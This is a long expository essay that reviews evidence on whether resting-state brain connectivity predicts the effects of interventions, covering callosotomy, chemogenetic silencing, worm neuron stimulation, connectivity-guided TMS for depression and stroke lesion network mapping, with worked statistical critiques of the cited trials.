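Some of the errors must come from the atlas. Many of the effects in the default network occurred near its borders, and some of those electrodes may have been in a neighbouring network. *Targeting intracranial electrical stimulation to network regions defined within individuals*, a 2025 preprint, avoids this problem by mapping the networks within each epilepsy patient. It reports that single pulses near a network's own regions were more likely to evoke responses within that network, and that longer trains were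 more likely to produce effects related to its function. Stimulation worked best in white matter close to the target, in an area that the target network mostly filled. These results are good evidence that correlations help predict where a pulse will spread. But the map isn't sufficient by itself, because whether a network responds also depends on which fibres the current stimulates. Trials of TMS for depression have begun to test whether individual maps improve treatment.

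### Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres

Matching regions on the left and right have some of the strongest correlations in a resting-state map. The obvious explanation is the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. For *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity* (2017), Roland, Snyder and colleagues scanned 22 patients before the operation and, in most cases, a day after it. Sixteen had the whole band cut, and correlations between their hemispheres fell sharply. The correlations had not recovered in three patients scanned again two to seven years later.

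The loss was uneven in a way that a simple wiring account doesn't predict. After a complete cut of the corpus callosum, correlations between matching association areas in the frontal and parietal lobes dropped almost to zero. In the primary sensory, motor and visual areas, they fell but did not disappear. Callosal fibres are sparse in parts of those areas, which also have strong links to the thalamus, so shared input from the thalamus may keep the two sides correlated. Stimulation also has its most predictable effects in these kinds of regions. A region can respond predictably to a local current even if its long-range correlations come from somewhere else.

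The other six patients kept the fibres at the back of the callosum. Their frontal regions had lost their direct fibres just as completely, yet the correlations between them fell less. Roland and colleagues suggest that signals were going from front to back within one hemisphere, across the remaining fibres, and forward again in the other. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full inter-hemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, report a more striking version of this in adults. Patients with partial cuts kept widespread correlations between the hemispheres and showed no signs of behavioural disconnection, even with only about 1 cm of callosum left, and only a complete cut caused extensive disruption.

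An experiment on three macaques had a similar result. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, a review of such experiments, reports that cutting the callosum alone had rather subtle effects on the correlations, but that also cutting the anterior commissure, a much smaller bundle, reduced them drastically. The human cases don't fit neatly with the idea that the anterior commissure can maintain the correlations by itself. Roland and colleagues describe a six-year-old boy who kept his anterior commissure and still lost most of the correlation, and another patient who lost both bundles and had some correlation four decades later.

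The correlation does nearly disappear when enough of the connections are cut. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* reports on two patients whose surgeons had disconnected one hemisphere. The correlation between their hemispheres was 0.09 in one patient and 0.03 in the other, while the medians for their comparison groups were 0.50 and 0.75. Resting correlations therefore depend on real connections, and shared breathing or blood pressure can't explain most of them. But a scan taken before surgery doesn't show which connections matter. The left and right frontal lobes are strongly correlated whether the signal crosses between them directly or indirectly, and the effect of a particular cut depends on which route the signal takes.

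### Silencing one region

Silencing a region, unlike cutting its connections, leaves them in place but changes what the region sends along them. In *The rhesus monkey connectome predicts disrupted functional networks*, Grayson, Bliss-Moreau and colleagues (2016) used chemogenetics to silence the amygdala, a deep structure with widespread connections to the cortex, in four macaques. They scanned each animal under anaesthesia, once with the activating drug and once with salt water. The drug reduced the correlation between activity in the amygdala and in other regions, mostly those that had correlated with it beforehand. The more amygdala neurons carried the drug's receptor, the larger the drop ($r = -0.87$ across the eight amygdalae).

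Grayson and colleagues then tried to predict the changes across the whole cortex, using a map of anatomical connections that earlier researchers had traced in monkeys. Their measure, called communicability, counts every route between two regions and gives short routes more weight. In its standard form,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(A^k)_{ij}}{k!}$$

where $A$ is the table of connection strengths and $(A^k)_{ij}$ adds up all the routes of $k$ steps from region $i$ to region $j$. They deleted the amygdala from the table and recalculated $G$. The predicted changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.70 for pairs that included the amygdala and at 0.46 for pairs of cortical regions. In terms of variance explained, that is about half and about a fifth.

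They also checked whether deleting any other region would have done equally well. For the direct effects, the amygdala gave the best match of all. For the indirect ones, a neighbouring part of the cingulate cortex did slightly better, so the method could roughly locate the disturbance but not pin it down. This is among the best results for predicting a disturbance from a map, and the map was mainly an anatomical one. (Someone had previously adjusted its connection strengths to reproduce resting correlations. The unadjusted version scored 0.65 and 0.43.)

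But the touch and movement areas, which had correlated least with the amygdala, became more strongly correlated with one another. Deleting a region can only lower $G$ or leave it unchanged, so this model could at best predict little change there.

Even the drop in the amygdala's own connectivity may not be general. *The neural basis of resting-state fMRI functional connectivity in fronto-limbic circuits*, a 2024 follow-up in two macaques, reports that silencing the amygdala increased its connectivity. The researchers used a different activating drug and lighter anaesthesia than in the first experiment. That experiment had only four animals and the follow-up only two, so it is hard to say whether either difference explains the reversal.

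Rocchi, Canella and colleagues (2022), in *Increased fMRI connectivity upon chemogenetic inhibition of the mouse prefrontal cortex*, ran larger experiments and also recorded with electrodes. They expected that reducing activity in the prefrontal cortex would weaken its correlations with the regions it sends fibres to. They gave 16 mice an extra potassium channel that made prefrontal neurons less excitable for weeks, and compared them with 19 controls. Connectivity rose between the prefrontal cortex and the thalamus, and along the midline of the cortex. In 15 other mice, they used a drug to silence the same area within minutes. Connectivity rose again, and also rose under a second kind of anaesthetic. Two manipulations that increased firing in the prefrontal cortex both lowered its connectivity with other cortical regions.

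The electrode recordings suggested why. Silencing removed most of the prefrontal cortex's firing, but what remained was more closely tied to slow rhythms, below about four cycles a second, that many regions share. The scanner is sensitive mainly to slow fluctuations, so it registered a stronger connection even though the prefrontal cortex was sending less of its own information.

The same thing can happen in the toy network with a hidden driver, where $A$ and $B$ correlate at 0.5 only because both follow $Z$. Suppose that silencing $A$ cuts the variance of its private noise $e_A$ from 1 to a quarter and leaves the shared rhythm $Z$ alone. The correlation becomes

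$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 2}} \approx 0.63$$

although $A$ has less activity than before and never influenced $B$ in the first place. If silencing had mostly removed $A$'s share of $Z$, the correlation would have fallen. Someone who knew only the original 0.5 could not tell which of these to expect.

The regions that became more connected in these mice were the ones that receive dense fibres from the prefrontal cortex. Anatomy therefore predicted where connectivity would change, but not whether it would rise or fall. Arousal may also affect the direction of the change. Rocchi and colleagues cite work in awake people in which inhibitory TMS over the motor cortex raised connectivity, and an experiment in awake, restrained rats in which silencing part of the cingulate cortex lowered it.

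Damage at different sites can also change connectivity in opposite directions. In the simulations in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, removing an area near the left angular gyrus increased coupling within that hemisphere and reduced coupling between hemispheres, while removing part of the right frontal lobe reduced both. The effects of real lesions can also change over time. The review of primate experiments describes two monkeys with damage to the left prefrontal cortex, whose frontal connectivity dropped and then returned almost to normal within eight weeks. After a second lesion on the right, frontal connectivity stayed disrupted, and connectivity between the frontal and parietal lobes rose.

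### One neuron at a time in a worm

All of these experiments disturb thousands of neurons or more and record from a small part of the brain, or from blood. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have mapped nearly all the synapses between them. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023) used light to excite single neurons in the heads of 113 worms, one every 30 seconds, while a microscope recorded calcium levels in the others as a sign of activity. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6%), exciting the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Their criteria were strict, and for many of the remaining pairs they could not tell whether the first neuron affected the second.

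The team then simulated the same experiment on the wiring diagram, with the strength of each link taken from the synapses and its sign estimated from gene activity. Pairs that the simulation expected to respond strongly did tend to respond more. As a prediction of how large each response would be, however, the simulation failed. Its R² was below zero. That is possible because

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

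where $y$ is a measured response, $\hat y$ its prediction and $\bar y$ the average response. A negative value means that guessing the average for every pair would have given smaller errors. Letting the computer choose the best strength and sign for every existing link improved the fit, but it remained poor.

The wiring predicts responses poorly partly because neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing molecules that drift to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack much of this signalling. Fewer pairs responded, and the responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring, though still not well. This signalling can also change whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY through a synapse, but it excites AIY instead because it also releases a peptide. Many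 other pairs responded differently from one trial or animal to the next, sometimes switching between excitation and inhibition.

In Crocker's patients, fibre scans predicted how a disturbance spreads over long distances better than correlations did. But in the worm, even a nearly complete wiring diagram, mapped to single synapses, isn't enough to predict the spread. The diagram shows which connections exist, but whether a connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly, depends on chemistry and on the state of the animal.

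Randi and colleagues also found that the responses they measured predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Correlations in an undisturbed worm therefore reflect how signals travel through it. But predicting correlations from the effects of interventions is easier than the reverse. Because of observational equivalence, this result doesn't mean that someone could have predicted what exciting each neuron would do by watching undisturbed worms.

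## Choosing where to stimulate the brain in depression

Depression treatment is a rare case in which researchers have followed a correlation from the first brain scans to randomised trials. The US regulator cleared TMS for depression in 2008, and doctors usually aim it at the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a large area behind the upper forehead. Most clinics find the spot by measuring the scalp. Since 2012, some researchers have argued for choosing the spot from a resting-state map instead. Their evidence looked very strong at first but much weaker in larger samples. A small trial in 2026 still found that patients improved more when the spot was chosen from a scan, though the trial used a different map from the original one.

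### The subgenual hypothesis

The subgenual cingulate, a small region deep in the midline of the brain, tends to be overactive in depression, but a TMS coil can't reach it directly. At rest, its activity tends to fall when activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex rises, so the two are anticorrelated. If stimulating the prefrontal cortex helps by quietening the subgenual cingulate, the prefrontal sites most strongly anticorrelated with it should be the best targets.

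Michael Fox and colleagues (2012), in *Efficacy of transcranial magnetic stimulation targets for depression*, took prefrontal sites from earlier treatment studies and measured their connectivity in scans of 98 healthy people. The more effective sites were more anticorrelated with the subgenual cingulate. The pattern held in scans of 13 patients with depression, where anticorrelation accounted for 66% of the variance in the sites' estimated efficacy. A second map, based on many regions instead of one, accounted for 76%. Gibson, Vakhtin and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Hemispheric Asymmetry in Mood Regulation*, reported the figure as 70%.

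These percentages describe differences between sites, not between patients, and the efficacy of each site came from an equation in earlier work. A close fit between averages is a poor guide to individual cases, as with the seven network averages in Kieran Fox's stimulation data. The 70% therefore does not estimate how well a scan would predict one patient's recovery.

A hidden driver could cause the anticorrelation, as in the first toy network. Some of it may also come from how researchers process the scans. They often subtract the brain's average signal from every region to remove disturbances that affect the whole image. In an imaginary brain with three independent, equally variable regions, this subtraction alone would make each pair correlate at −0.5. The effect is much smaller with hundreds of independent regions, but real regions aren't independent. Even so, the map could rank the sites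 correctly.

### How the correlation shrank

Weigand and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective Validation That Subgenual Connectivity Predicts Antidepressant Efficacy of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, tested the hypothesis on individual patients. They recorded where the coil had been for 25 people in Boston and looked up each spot in an average connectivity map from 1,000 healthy volunteers. Patients improved more if their spot was more anticorrelated with the subgenual cingulate ($r = -0.55$). In a second group, in Michigan, connectivity predicted the response to real stimulation ($r = -0.52$) but not to sham (placebo) stimulation. Only 12 of the Michigan patients went on to receive real stimulation, and in a group that small, a correlation of that size passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test.

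"Prospective" here means that the hypothesis came first. Researchers didn't use the map to choose anyone's stimulation site. Nor did they in a randomised trial with US veterans, in which Rosen and colleagues found significant anticorrelation at the location where responders had received stimulation but not at the nonresponders' location. The trial randomised who got real stimulation, but not where the coil was placed.

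Elbau, Lynch and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Connectivity Mapping for rTMS Target Selection in Depression*, had far more data, from 295 patients in a Canadian trial, each with their own scans. The correlation between connectivity and improvement was −0.16, and it appeared only when they modelled the electric field in each patient's head. The cruder approximation used in many earlier studies showed no significant association. They think that even −0.16 may overstate the relationship, since they pooled the data in the most favourable way and reported the symptom scale that gave the stronger result. The trial also had no sham group, so connectivity might partly predict the placebo response.

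The table puts these results on a common scale. Its last column gives the probability that, of two patients (or two sites, in the first row), the one with the more favourable connectivity does better. This probability is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(|r|)/\pi$ if connectivity and outcome both follow a bell curve.

| Source | Compared | $r$ | Variance explained | Better connectivity, better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
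| Michael Fox and colleagues | Published sites | −0.81 to −0.87 | 66–76% | 80–84% |
| Weigand and colleagues | 25 patients | −0.55 | 30% | 69% |
| Elbau and colleagues | 295 patients | −0.16 | 3% | 55% |

(A variance of exactly 3% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.17. The square of 0.16 is 2.6%, which rounds to 3%.)

Explaining 3% of the variance does very little to help predict how much one patient will improve. Self-rated symptoms in the Canadian trial fell by 37% on average, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. A patient whose stimulation site was one standard deviation more anticorrelated than average could expect to improve by $0.16 \times 34$, or about 5 points, more than average. The standard deviation around that prediction is $34\sqrt{1-0.16^2}$, or 33.6 points, so the scan reduces the doctor's uncertainty by about 1%.

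Elbau and colleagues think small samples may be enough to explain why the estimate fell so far, since the median earlier study had only 25 patients. They drew random subsets of their own patients and report that correlations of −0.50 or stronger were common even in groups of 50. That is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, a 0.2% chance of finding −0.49 or stronger in 47 randomly drawn patients. Selective publication of significant results would make their explanation more plausible. A study of 25 patients needs a correlation of about 0.40 in magnitude to reach significance, so if the true magnitude is 0.16, any significant result overstates it by a factor of at least 2.5. But some researchers published negative results, so selection is probably not the whole explanation either.

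The two patient studies also asked somewhat different questions. Weigand's coils landed in different places, and the average map scored those places. In the Canadian trial, doctors aimed at the same standard coordinate in everyone, so most of the variation had to come from differences between the patients' brains, along with noise. A narrower range of connectivity produces a weaker correlation even if connectivity matters just as much. If the standard deviation of connectivity shrinks by a factor $k$ and nothing else changes, the correlation becomes

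$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

With $k = 0.5$, a correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.16. Nobody has established the value of $k$ here, but the Canadian result is better evidence about what a personal scan adds when stimulation is already near a standard target than about the difference between a good site and a bad one.

Gregory, Siddiqi and colleagues (2025), in *Proximity to an SGC-DLPFC Individualized Functional Target and outcomes*, studied personal targets in 501 patients from two trials, all of whom had received TMS at a single group target chosen from functional connectivity. The researchers used each patient's own scan to estimate the ideal spot and measured its distance from the group target. Patients whose ideal spot was closer did no better. This was true for both the subgenual map and a newer "causal depression circuit", which Siddiqi, Michael Fox and colleagues had derived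 partly from brain lesions. Fox and Siddiqi also co-wrote this paper, and they had reason to hope for a positive result.

Elbau and colleagues had also found no link between improvement and distance from the ideal subgenual spot. But the two papers share four authors and may share many patients, so they shouldn't count as fully independent. And most of the ideal spots in Gregory and colleagues' data were within 2 cm of the group target. If the group target was already good enough for nearly everyone, distance from a patient's own ideal spot would barely predict improvement.

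Personal targets can also be unstable. *Limits and reproducibility of resting-state functional MRI definition of DLPFC targets* reports that a person's ideal subgenual-based target moved by more than 37 mm on average from one scan to another. With twice as much data (half an hour of scanning on each of two days), it still moved by 25 mm. Other methods may do better, but a target that moves this much could easily be farther from the person's true best site than the group target is.

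### Breathing in the scanner

Connectivity predicted improvement best in patients with the noisiest scans, although Elbau and colleagues had expected it to do so in patients with clean ones. To find out why, three of the researchers scored all 590 scans for signs of irregular breathing, without knowing the results. In one pattern, burst breathing, breaths repeatedly become deeper and then shallower. These changes alter the carbon dioxide in the blood, which alters blood flow, so bands of higher and lower signal pass across the whole brain.

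The scans of 47 patients showed clear signs of burst breathing, and in these patients the correlation between connectivity and improvement was −0.49. In the other 248 it was −0.09, which is not significantly different from zero. General scan noise didn't explain the difference, since the correlation was only −0.12 in 47 patients with equally noisy scans but no burst breathing.

Breathing during the scan can't fully explain the map's results, because it gives no obvious reason for one stimulation site to work better than another. The researchers suggest that the bands reach different brain networks at slightly different times. After the average signal is subtracted, this timing difference would exaggerate the contrast between the default network, which often includes the subgenual cingulate, and the prefrontal networks near the coil. The scan might then show more clearly which network the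 coil was stimulating, and that network might be what matters for recovery. Alternatively, people who breathe this way may have a kind of depression in which subgenual connectivity matters more. The trial didn't record breathing directly, and the researchers found the subgroup only after looking through the data, so the result needs replication before anyone builds on it.

Other evidence also suggests that the subgenual cingulate isn't special. When the same team divided the cortex into 360 regions, the stimulated site's connectivity to 70 of them correlated with improvement at the 5% level, compared with the 18 expected by chance. The left subgenual region ranked fourth and the right one eighteenth. The subgenual cingulate may therefore be only one marker of a much wider pattern, like $A$ in the toy network with a hidden driver.

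The surgical cases described earlier showed that most resting correlation depends on real connections rather than breathing. But targeting relies on small differences in correlation between neighbouring spots or between patients, and breathing can change these considerably.

### Trials that test stimulation but not the map

A trial can show that a treatment works without showing that the map behind it is any good. Let $s$ be the site the map favours, $s'$ another plausible site and $y$ the patient's improvement. The value of the map is the difference

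$$E[y \mid do(\text{stimulate } s)] - E[y \mid do(\text{stimulate } s')]$$

Many trials instead compare real with sham stimulation at $s$. If every spot in the left prefrontal cortex worked equally well, those trials would still show a benefit, but the difference above would be zero.

The best-known example is Stanford's accelerated protocol, called SAINT or SNT, which gives ten sessions a day for five days at the spot most anticorrelated with the subgenual cingulate. In an early trial without a control group, about 90% of patients went into remission. In the sham-controlled trial that followed, with 29 patients, depression scores four weeks after treatment had fallen by 52.5% with real stimulation and by 11.1% with sham. This is strong evidence that the protocol as a whole works. But both groups had targets from the same map, and the protocol also differs from ordinary TMS in its schedule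 and its much higher dose, so its high remission rates don't establish whether using the scan to choose the target helps.

*Connectivity-guided accelerated theta burst stimulation as augmentation for inpatient treatment-resistant depression* (Müller, Onken and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 51 hospital patients in Germany, who had three sessions a day for two weeks. Symptom scores fell by at least half in 42.3% of the patients who received real stimulation and 13.0% of the sham group. The benefit was large on the interviewers' ratings (0.89 standard deviations) and small on the patients' own (0.22). The researchers used connectivity to choose the stimulation site, but both groups again had the subgenual target, so the trial didn't test whether choosing the site this way helps.

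### Trials that compare targets

The largest comparison, *Connectivity-guided intermittent theta burst versus repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Morriss et al., 2024), included 255 patients at five centres. Over 26 weeks, the group with a scan-guided target scored 0.31 points lower on a standard depression scale than the group with a standard target (95% interval from 1.87 lower to 1.24 higher). The researchers had set 3 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients, so the trial rules out a worthwhile advantage for its guided treatment as a whole. Both groups improved by about 8 points.

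That result doesn't count directly against the subgenual hypothesis, because the guided target came from a different map. The researchers targeted the prefrontal spot that seemed to receive the strongest influence from the right anterior insula, inferring the direction of influence from time lags between the two signals. Granger causality, another way to infer direction from recordings, had already done poorly in Crocker's epilepsy patients.

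The two groups also received different patterns of stimulation. The guided group received intermittent theta-burst stimulation, which delivers pulses in short rapid bursts, and the other group received conventional repetitive TMS. If the bursts worked slightly less well, they could have hidden a benefit from the guided site, but probably not a large one, because the Canadian trial had found the two patterns about equally effective. The researchers also located the standard target more accurately than most clinics do, using a structural MRI scan of each patient's brain.

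A smaller trial at the University of Pennsylvania did use the subgenual cingulate. It randomly assigned 51 patients with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or both to stimulation at a scan-guided site or at a spot 6 cm in front of the motor cortex, then switched each patient to the other site. Improvement from the first course carried over into the second, so the researchers analysed only the first. Depression scores fell by 2.5 points more with the guided site ($p = 0.019$). But the researchers had chosen the prefrontal site with the strongest *positive* correlation with the subgenual cingulate, the reverse of the original hypothesis, because earlier experiments combining TMS with scanning suggested that stimulating such sites affected the subgenual cingulate more. If the result is right, it supports using scans but not anticorrelation. Neither the patients nor the clinicians were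 blind to the order of the sites, which makes a difference of 2.5 points on a questionnaire less convincing.

Mass General Brigham's *Personalized Brain Imaging May Improve Outcomes for Treatment-Resistant Depression* describes the cleanest comparison so far, a June 2026 trial by Joseph Taylor and colleagues in Boston. They gave 40 patients the same accelerated treatment, half at a target chosen from a brain scan and half at a target chosen from scalp measurements. Neither the patients nor the raters knew which target was used. According to BBRF's *Accelerated TMS Guided by Individualized fMRI Connectivity Targeting Outperformed Conventional Targeting* (2026), a report from the foundation that funded the trial, both groups received 90,000 pulses over five days, with live tracking to keep the coil in place. The scan-guided target was the prefrontal spot most strongly connected to the depression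 circuit derived from lesions and stimulation sites, so this trial, too, did not test subgenual anticorrelation.

A month after treatment, 80% of the guided group had responded, compared with 60% of the scalp group. That is 16 patients out of 20 against 12 out of 20. The usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20}} = 0.20 \pm 0.28$$

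or from about −8 to 48 percentage points. The trial team calculated that scanning five patients would produce one extra responder, which is simply 1 divided by 0.20. The same interval allows one extra responder for every two scans, or none at all, or slightly fewer responders than with scalp measurement.

The main result was stronger. UTHealth Houston's *Personalized Brain Mapping Improves Accelerated TMS Outcomes* (2026) reports a median fall on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, an interviewer's rating of symptoms, of 24 points in the guided group and 18 in the other. The groups differed significantly on this scale. Response rates can miss such a difference because they count someone who improved by 49% the same as someone who didn't improve at all. The team estimated the effect at 0.8 standard deviations. If that is the ordinary standardised difference between two groups, its 95% interval with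 20 patients in each is roughly 0.2 to 1.4, which ranges from a small gain to a very large one. Taylor, Fox and Siddiqi are also co-inventors on a provisional patent application related to the methods.

Taylor's result seems to conflict with the finding in 501 patients that being close to a personal target, from either map, made no difference, but both could be right. Taylor's patients each had a 41-minute scan of a type that gets much better signal from deep frontal regions, and their personal targets were reproducible. Taylor also compared personal targeting with scalp measurement, whereas the 501 other patients had all been stimulated at a good group target. Perhaps a fixed coordinate from an average map, with proper tracking of the coil, would have given Taylor's patients the same benefit without a functional scan. Gregory and colleagues call for trials that compare group targets with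 personal ones, using the same tracking for both.

A larger, forthcoming trial will compare scan-based with scalp-based targets. According to Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, its planned size is 160 patients and its purpose is to find out whether the scan contributes to the success of accelerated TMS. With 80 patients in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. That is more than enough if Taylor's estimate of 0.8 is close to the truth. But if the correlation of −0.16 in the Canadian data is causal, and a scan can find a site two standard deviations better connected than the usual one, the expected gain is only about 0.32 standard deviations. A trial would need around 300 patients to have the same chance of detecting that gain.

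## Predicting the effects of brain damage from connectivity maps

A doctor choosing where to aim a TMS coil needs a connectivity map only to rank the candidate sites. Predicting which abilities someone will lose after a stroke, and how badly, is harder. The location of the damage is the obvious predictor. A connectivity map might improve on it, because the death of one region can also disturb the regions it interacted with.

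Correlations in brain activity measured in patients after a stroke predict some deficits better than the location of the damage does, but correlations taken from a normative connectome, which is built from other people's scans, predict most deficits poorly. More than 200 papers have nonetheless discussed or used normative connectomes to map the networks behind symptoms, and neuroscientists have been arguing openly since January 2026 about whether those maps are meaningful.

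### Connectivity measured in the patient

In 2016, Joshua Siegel and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis tried to predict stroke patients' deficits from the location of the lesion and, separately, from resting-state scans. The scans better predicted deficits in verbal and visual memory, while lesion location better predicted deficits in movement and vision. Both worked well for language and attention.

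A plausible reason is that movement and vision each depend on a few compact pathways, so deficits in them depend mostly on whether the stroke hit those pathways. Memory probably relies more on interaction between distant regions, which lesions in many places can disrupt. Patients with worse deficits also tended to show the same two changes. Their hemispheres were less correlated with each other, and networks within a hemisphere that are usually distinct had become more alike. *Latent dimension linking functional connectivity with post-stroke deficits across multiple domains* (2025) likewise found that, in 81 patients two weeks after a stroke, a single pattern of connectivity was associated with several kinds of cognitive deficit. A scan may therefore partly measure how badly the stroke has disrupted the brain as a whole.

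These scans are useful for prognosis, but they record a brain that the stroke has already changed, so they can't be used to test whether a map of the intact brain predicts the effects of damage. That test would require scans from before the stroke, which hardly any patient has, so researchers usually substitute a normative connectome.

### Connectivity looked up in healthy people

Using a normative connectome is also more convenient than measuring each patient's own connectivity, because researchers need only an ordinary clinical scan that shows where the lesion is. Pini, Salvalaggio and colleagues (2021), in *A novel stroke lesion network mapping approach*, note that a robust resting-state analysis needs at least 15 minutes of scanning, that head movement easily spoils it, and that hospitals have no ready-made software for it.

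Salvalaggio, De Filippo De Grazia, Zorzi and colleagues (2020), in *Post-stroke deficit prediction from lesion and indirect structural and functional disconnection*, tested this on 132 people two weeks after their first stroke. Normative functional connectivity explained between 1% and 18% of the variance in most deficits, and 38% for loss of vision in the right half of the visual field. Lesion location and estimates of which nerve fibres the lesion had cut each explained far more, between 16% and 58% for every deficit except verbal memory (5% to 6%). The fibre estimates also relied on data from healthy people, so using other people's brains can't fully explain why normative functional connectivity predicted deficits poorly. Among patients who had their own resting-state scans, measured connectivity was clearly better than normative connectivity at predicting deficits.

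In every domain, though, the regions that contributed most to the normative maps' predictions were anatomically plausible, even where the predictions were nearly worthless, so someone who saw only the maps would have had no reason to doubt them.

Michael Fox's group replied in 2021 that the method does predict deficits after stroke. Pini and colleagues, from the same team as Salvalaggio, then tried to improve the method because they suspected noise was a problem. Fewer than a fifth of strokes stay within the cortex, and the BOLD signal in white matter is a quarter to a half weaker than in grey matter, so averaging the signal over a whole lesion mixes good data with bad. They kept only the voxels that best represented the main pattern of connectivity within each lesion. The resulting maps matched known brain networks more closely.

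They then predicted each patient's deficits with a model fitted to all the other patients. The table gives the variance explained (R²) by the standard method, by the improved one and by the lesion's location.

| Deficit | Patients | Standard connectivity | Improved connectivity | Lesion location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 110 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Attention | 93 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
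| Verbal memory | 85 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Spatial memory | 85 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Movement, one side | 48 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Movement, other side | 54 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Vision, one side | 23 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Vision, other side | 29 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

For language, an R² of 0.05 reduces the typical prediction error by only 2.5%, since $\sqrt{1-0.05} \approx 0.975$. Lesion location reduces it by about 25%. The improved maps had statistically significant correlations with language, attention and memory scores across the whole group, but they didn't give useful predictions for patients the model hadn't seen.

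The memory results are especially disappointing. Siegel's data from patients suggested that connectivity would add the most to predictions of memory, but the normative version explains only 3% to 9% of the variation in memory scores. Pini and colleagues think this is partly because the method finds regions directly connected to the lesion but misses changes among regions connected to it indirectly.

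### Why a borrowed map can't know more than the lesion

Some simple algebra gives another reason. Write a lesion as a row of numbers $\mathbf{m}$, with 1 for each damaged region and 0 for each intact one, and let $\mathbf{C}$ be the table of correlations between all pairs of regions in healthy people. The map for that lesion is then roughly $\mathbf{m}\mathbf{C}$. A linear model multiplies the map by some weights $\mathbf{w}$ to predict the deficit:

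$$\hat y = (\mathbf{m}\mathbf{C})\,\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{m}\,(\mathbf{C}\mathbf{w})$$

The right-hand side is a prediction from the lesion alone, with $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{w}$ as the weights. So a linear model could predict from the lesion's location anything it can predict from the borrowed map, given enough patients to learn the weights. Gao's proof about a language model's activations and its input uses the same logic. Two people with identical strokes get identical maps, even if only one brain has compensated. Scanning the patients themselves can reveal the difference.

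Real studies never have enough patients, and the connectome could help by supplying a good guess, that damage to two regions with similar connectivity has similar effects. But relying on connectivity also discards information, because lesions that differ in many ways have maps that differ in only a few. Before fitting their models, Pini and colleagues reduced each set of maps to the components that accounted for 95% of its variation. For the 110 patients with language scores, they needed 62 components for the lesions and seven for the improved connectivity maps.

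Still, adding the improved connectivity to lesion location raised the R² for language from 0.43 to 0.54, so the connectivity estimate may be useful as a supplement. The best evidence for this comes from *Post-stroke outcomes predicted from multivariate lesion-behaviour and lesion network mapping* (Bowren, Bruss and colleagues, 2022). One of its senior authors, Aaron Boes, helped to invent lesion network mapping.

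Bowren and colleagues used data from several hundred earlier patients in Iowa to find the spots where damage most impaired naming, comprehension or verbal memory, and data from 103 patients from two rehabilitation centres to do the same for arm movement. They placed small spheres, 5 mm in radius or diameter, at those spots and mapped what each sphere connected to, rather than mapping the connections of each patient's whole lesion. Then they measured how much of each map fell inside the lesions of a separate group of stroke patients, and used this to predict how those patients were doing a year later.

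| Outcome after a year | Lesion map alone | With functional and fibre networks added |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | 34.4% | 46.3% |
| Comprehension | 32.9% | 50.8% |
| Verbal memory | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| Arm movement | 27.7% | 37.9% |

Functional networks were the best single predictor of performance on both language tests. Adding fibre networks to the lesion map significantly improved predictions of arm movement, but adding functional networks did not. Neither addition significantly improved predictions of memory.

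The maps came from other patients, but Bowren and colleagues fitted the final regression weights in the same patients whose outcomes they were explaining, which makes models with many predictors look more accurate than they are. In an ordinary regression with 135 patients, adding ten predictors unrelated to naming would raise the variance explained from 34% to about 39% by chance. That could account for some of the gain, but I'd guess not all of it.

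The outcomes came from the same Washington University stroke project that supplied the patients for Salvalaggio and colleagues and Pini and colleagues. The more favourable result must therefore come mostly from the method, or from waiting a year, and not from a different kind of patient. The overlap also means that much of this evidence, for and against, rests on one group of people in St. Louis. Bowren and colleagues started from places where damage was already known to impair the ability in question, so their map drew on behavioural data before it used any connectivity data.

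### How lesion network mapping works

Most users of lesion network mapping want to find the network that scattered lesions with the same symptom have in common, not to predict one patient's deficits. *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) breaks the procedure into steps.

1. Researchers outline each patient's lesion and transfer it to a standard brain.
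2. They take a large set of resting-state scans, often from 1,000 healthy people. In each scan they average the signal within the lesion's outline and correlate it with every other voxel. A *t*-test at each voxel then checks whether the average correlation across the volunteers differs from zero, and researchers often keep only voxels where $|t|$ exceeds about 7.
3. They combine the maps from all the patients, by averaging them or by keeping voxels that show up for, say, at least 75% of the lesions.

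With a large sample, even very weak connections can pass the threshold in the second step. With 1,000 volunteers, $t$ is the average correlation divided by its standard deviation across people, times $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$. If the standard deviation is 0.2, an average correlation of 0.044 is enough to reach 7. A region with many weak connections will therefore pass the threshold for many different lesions.

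Some studies change the third step. Of the studies van den Heuvel's team reviewed, about 16% correlate the maps with the severity of patients' symptoms, and about 11% compare groups of patients.

### The same network for everything

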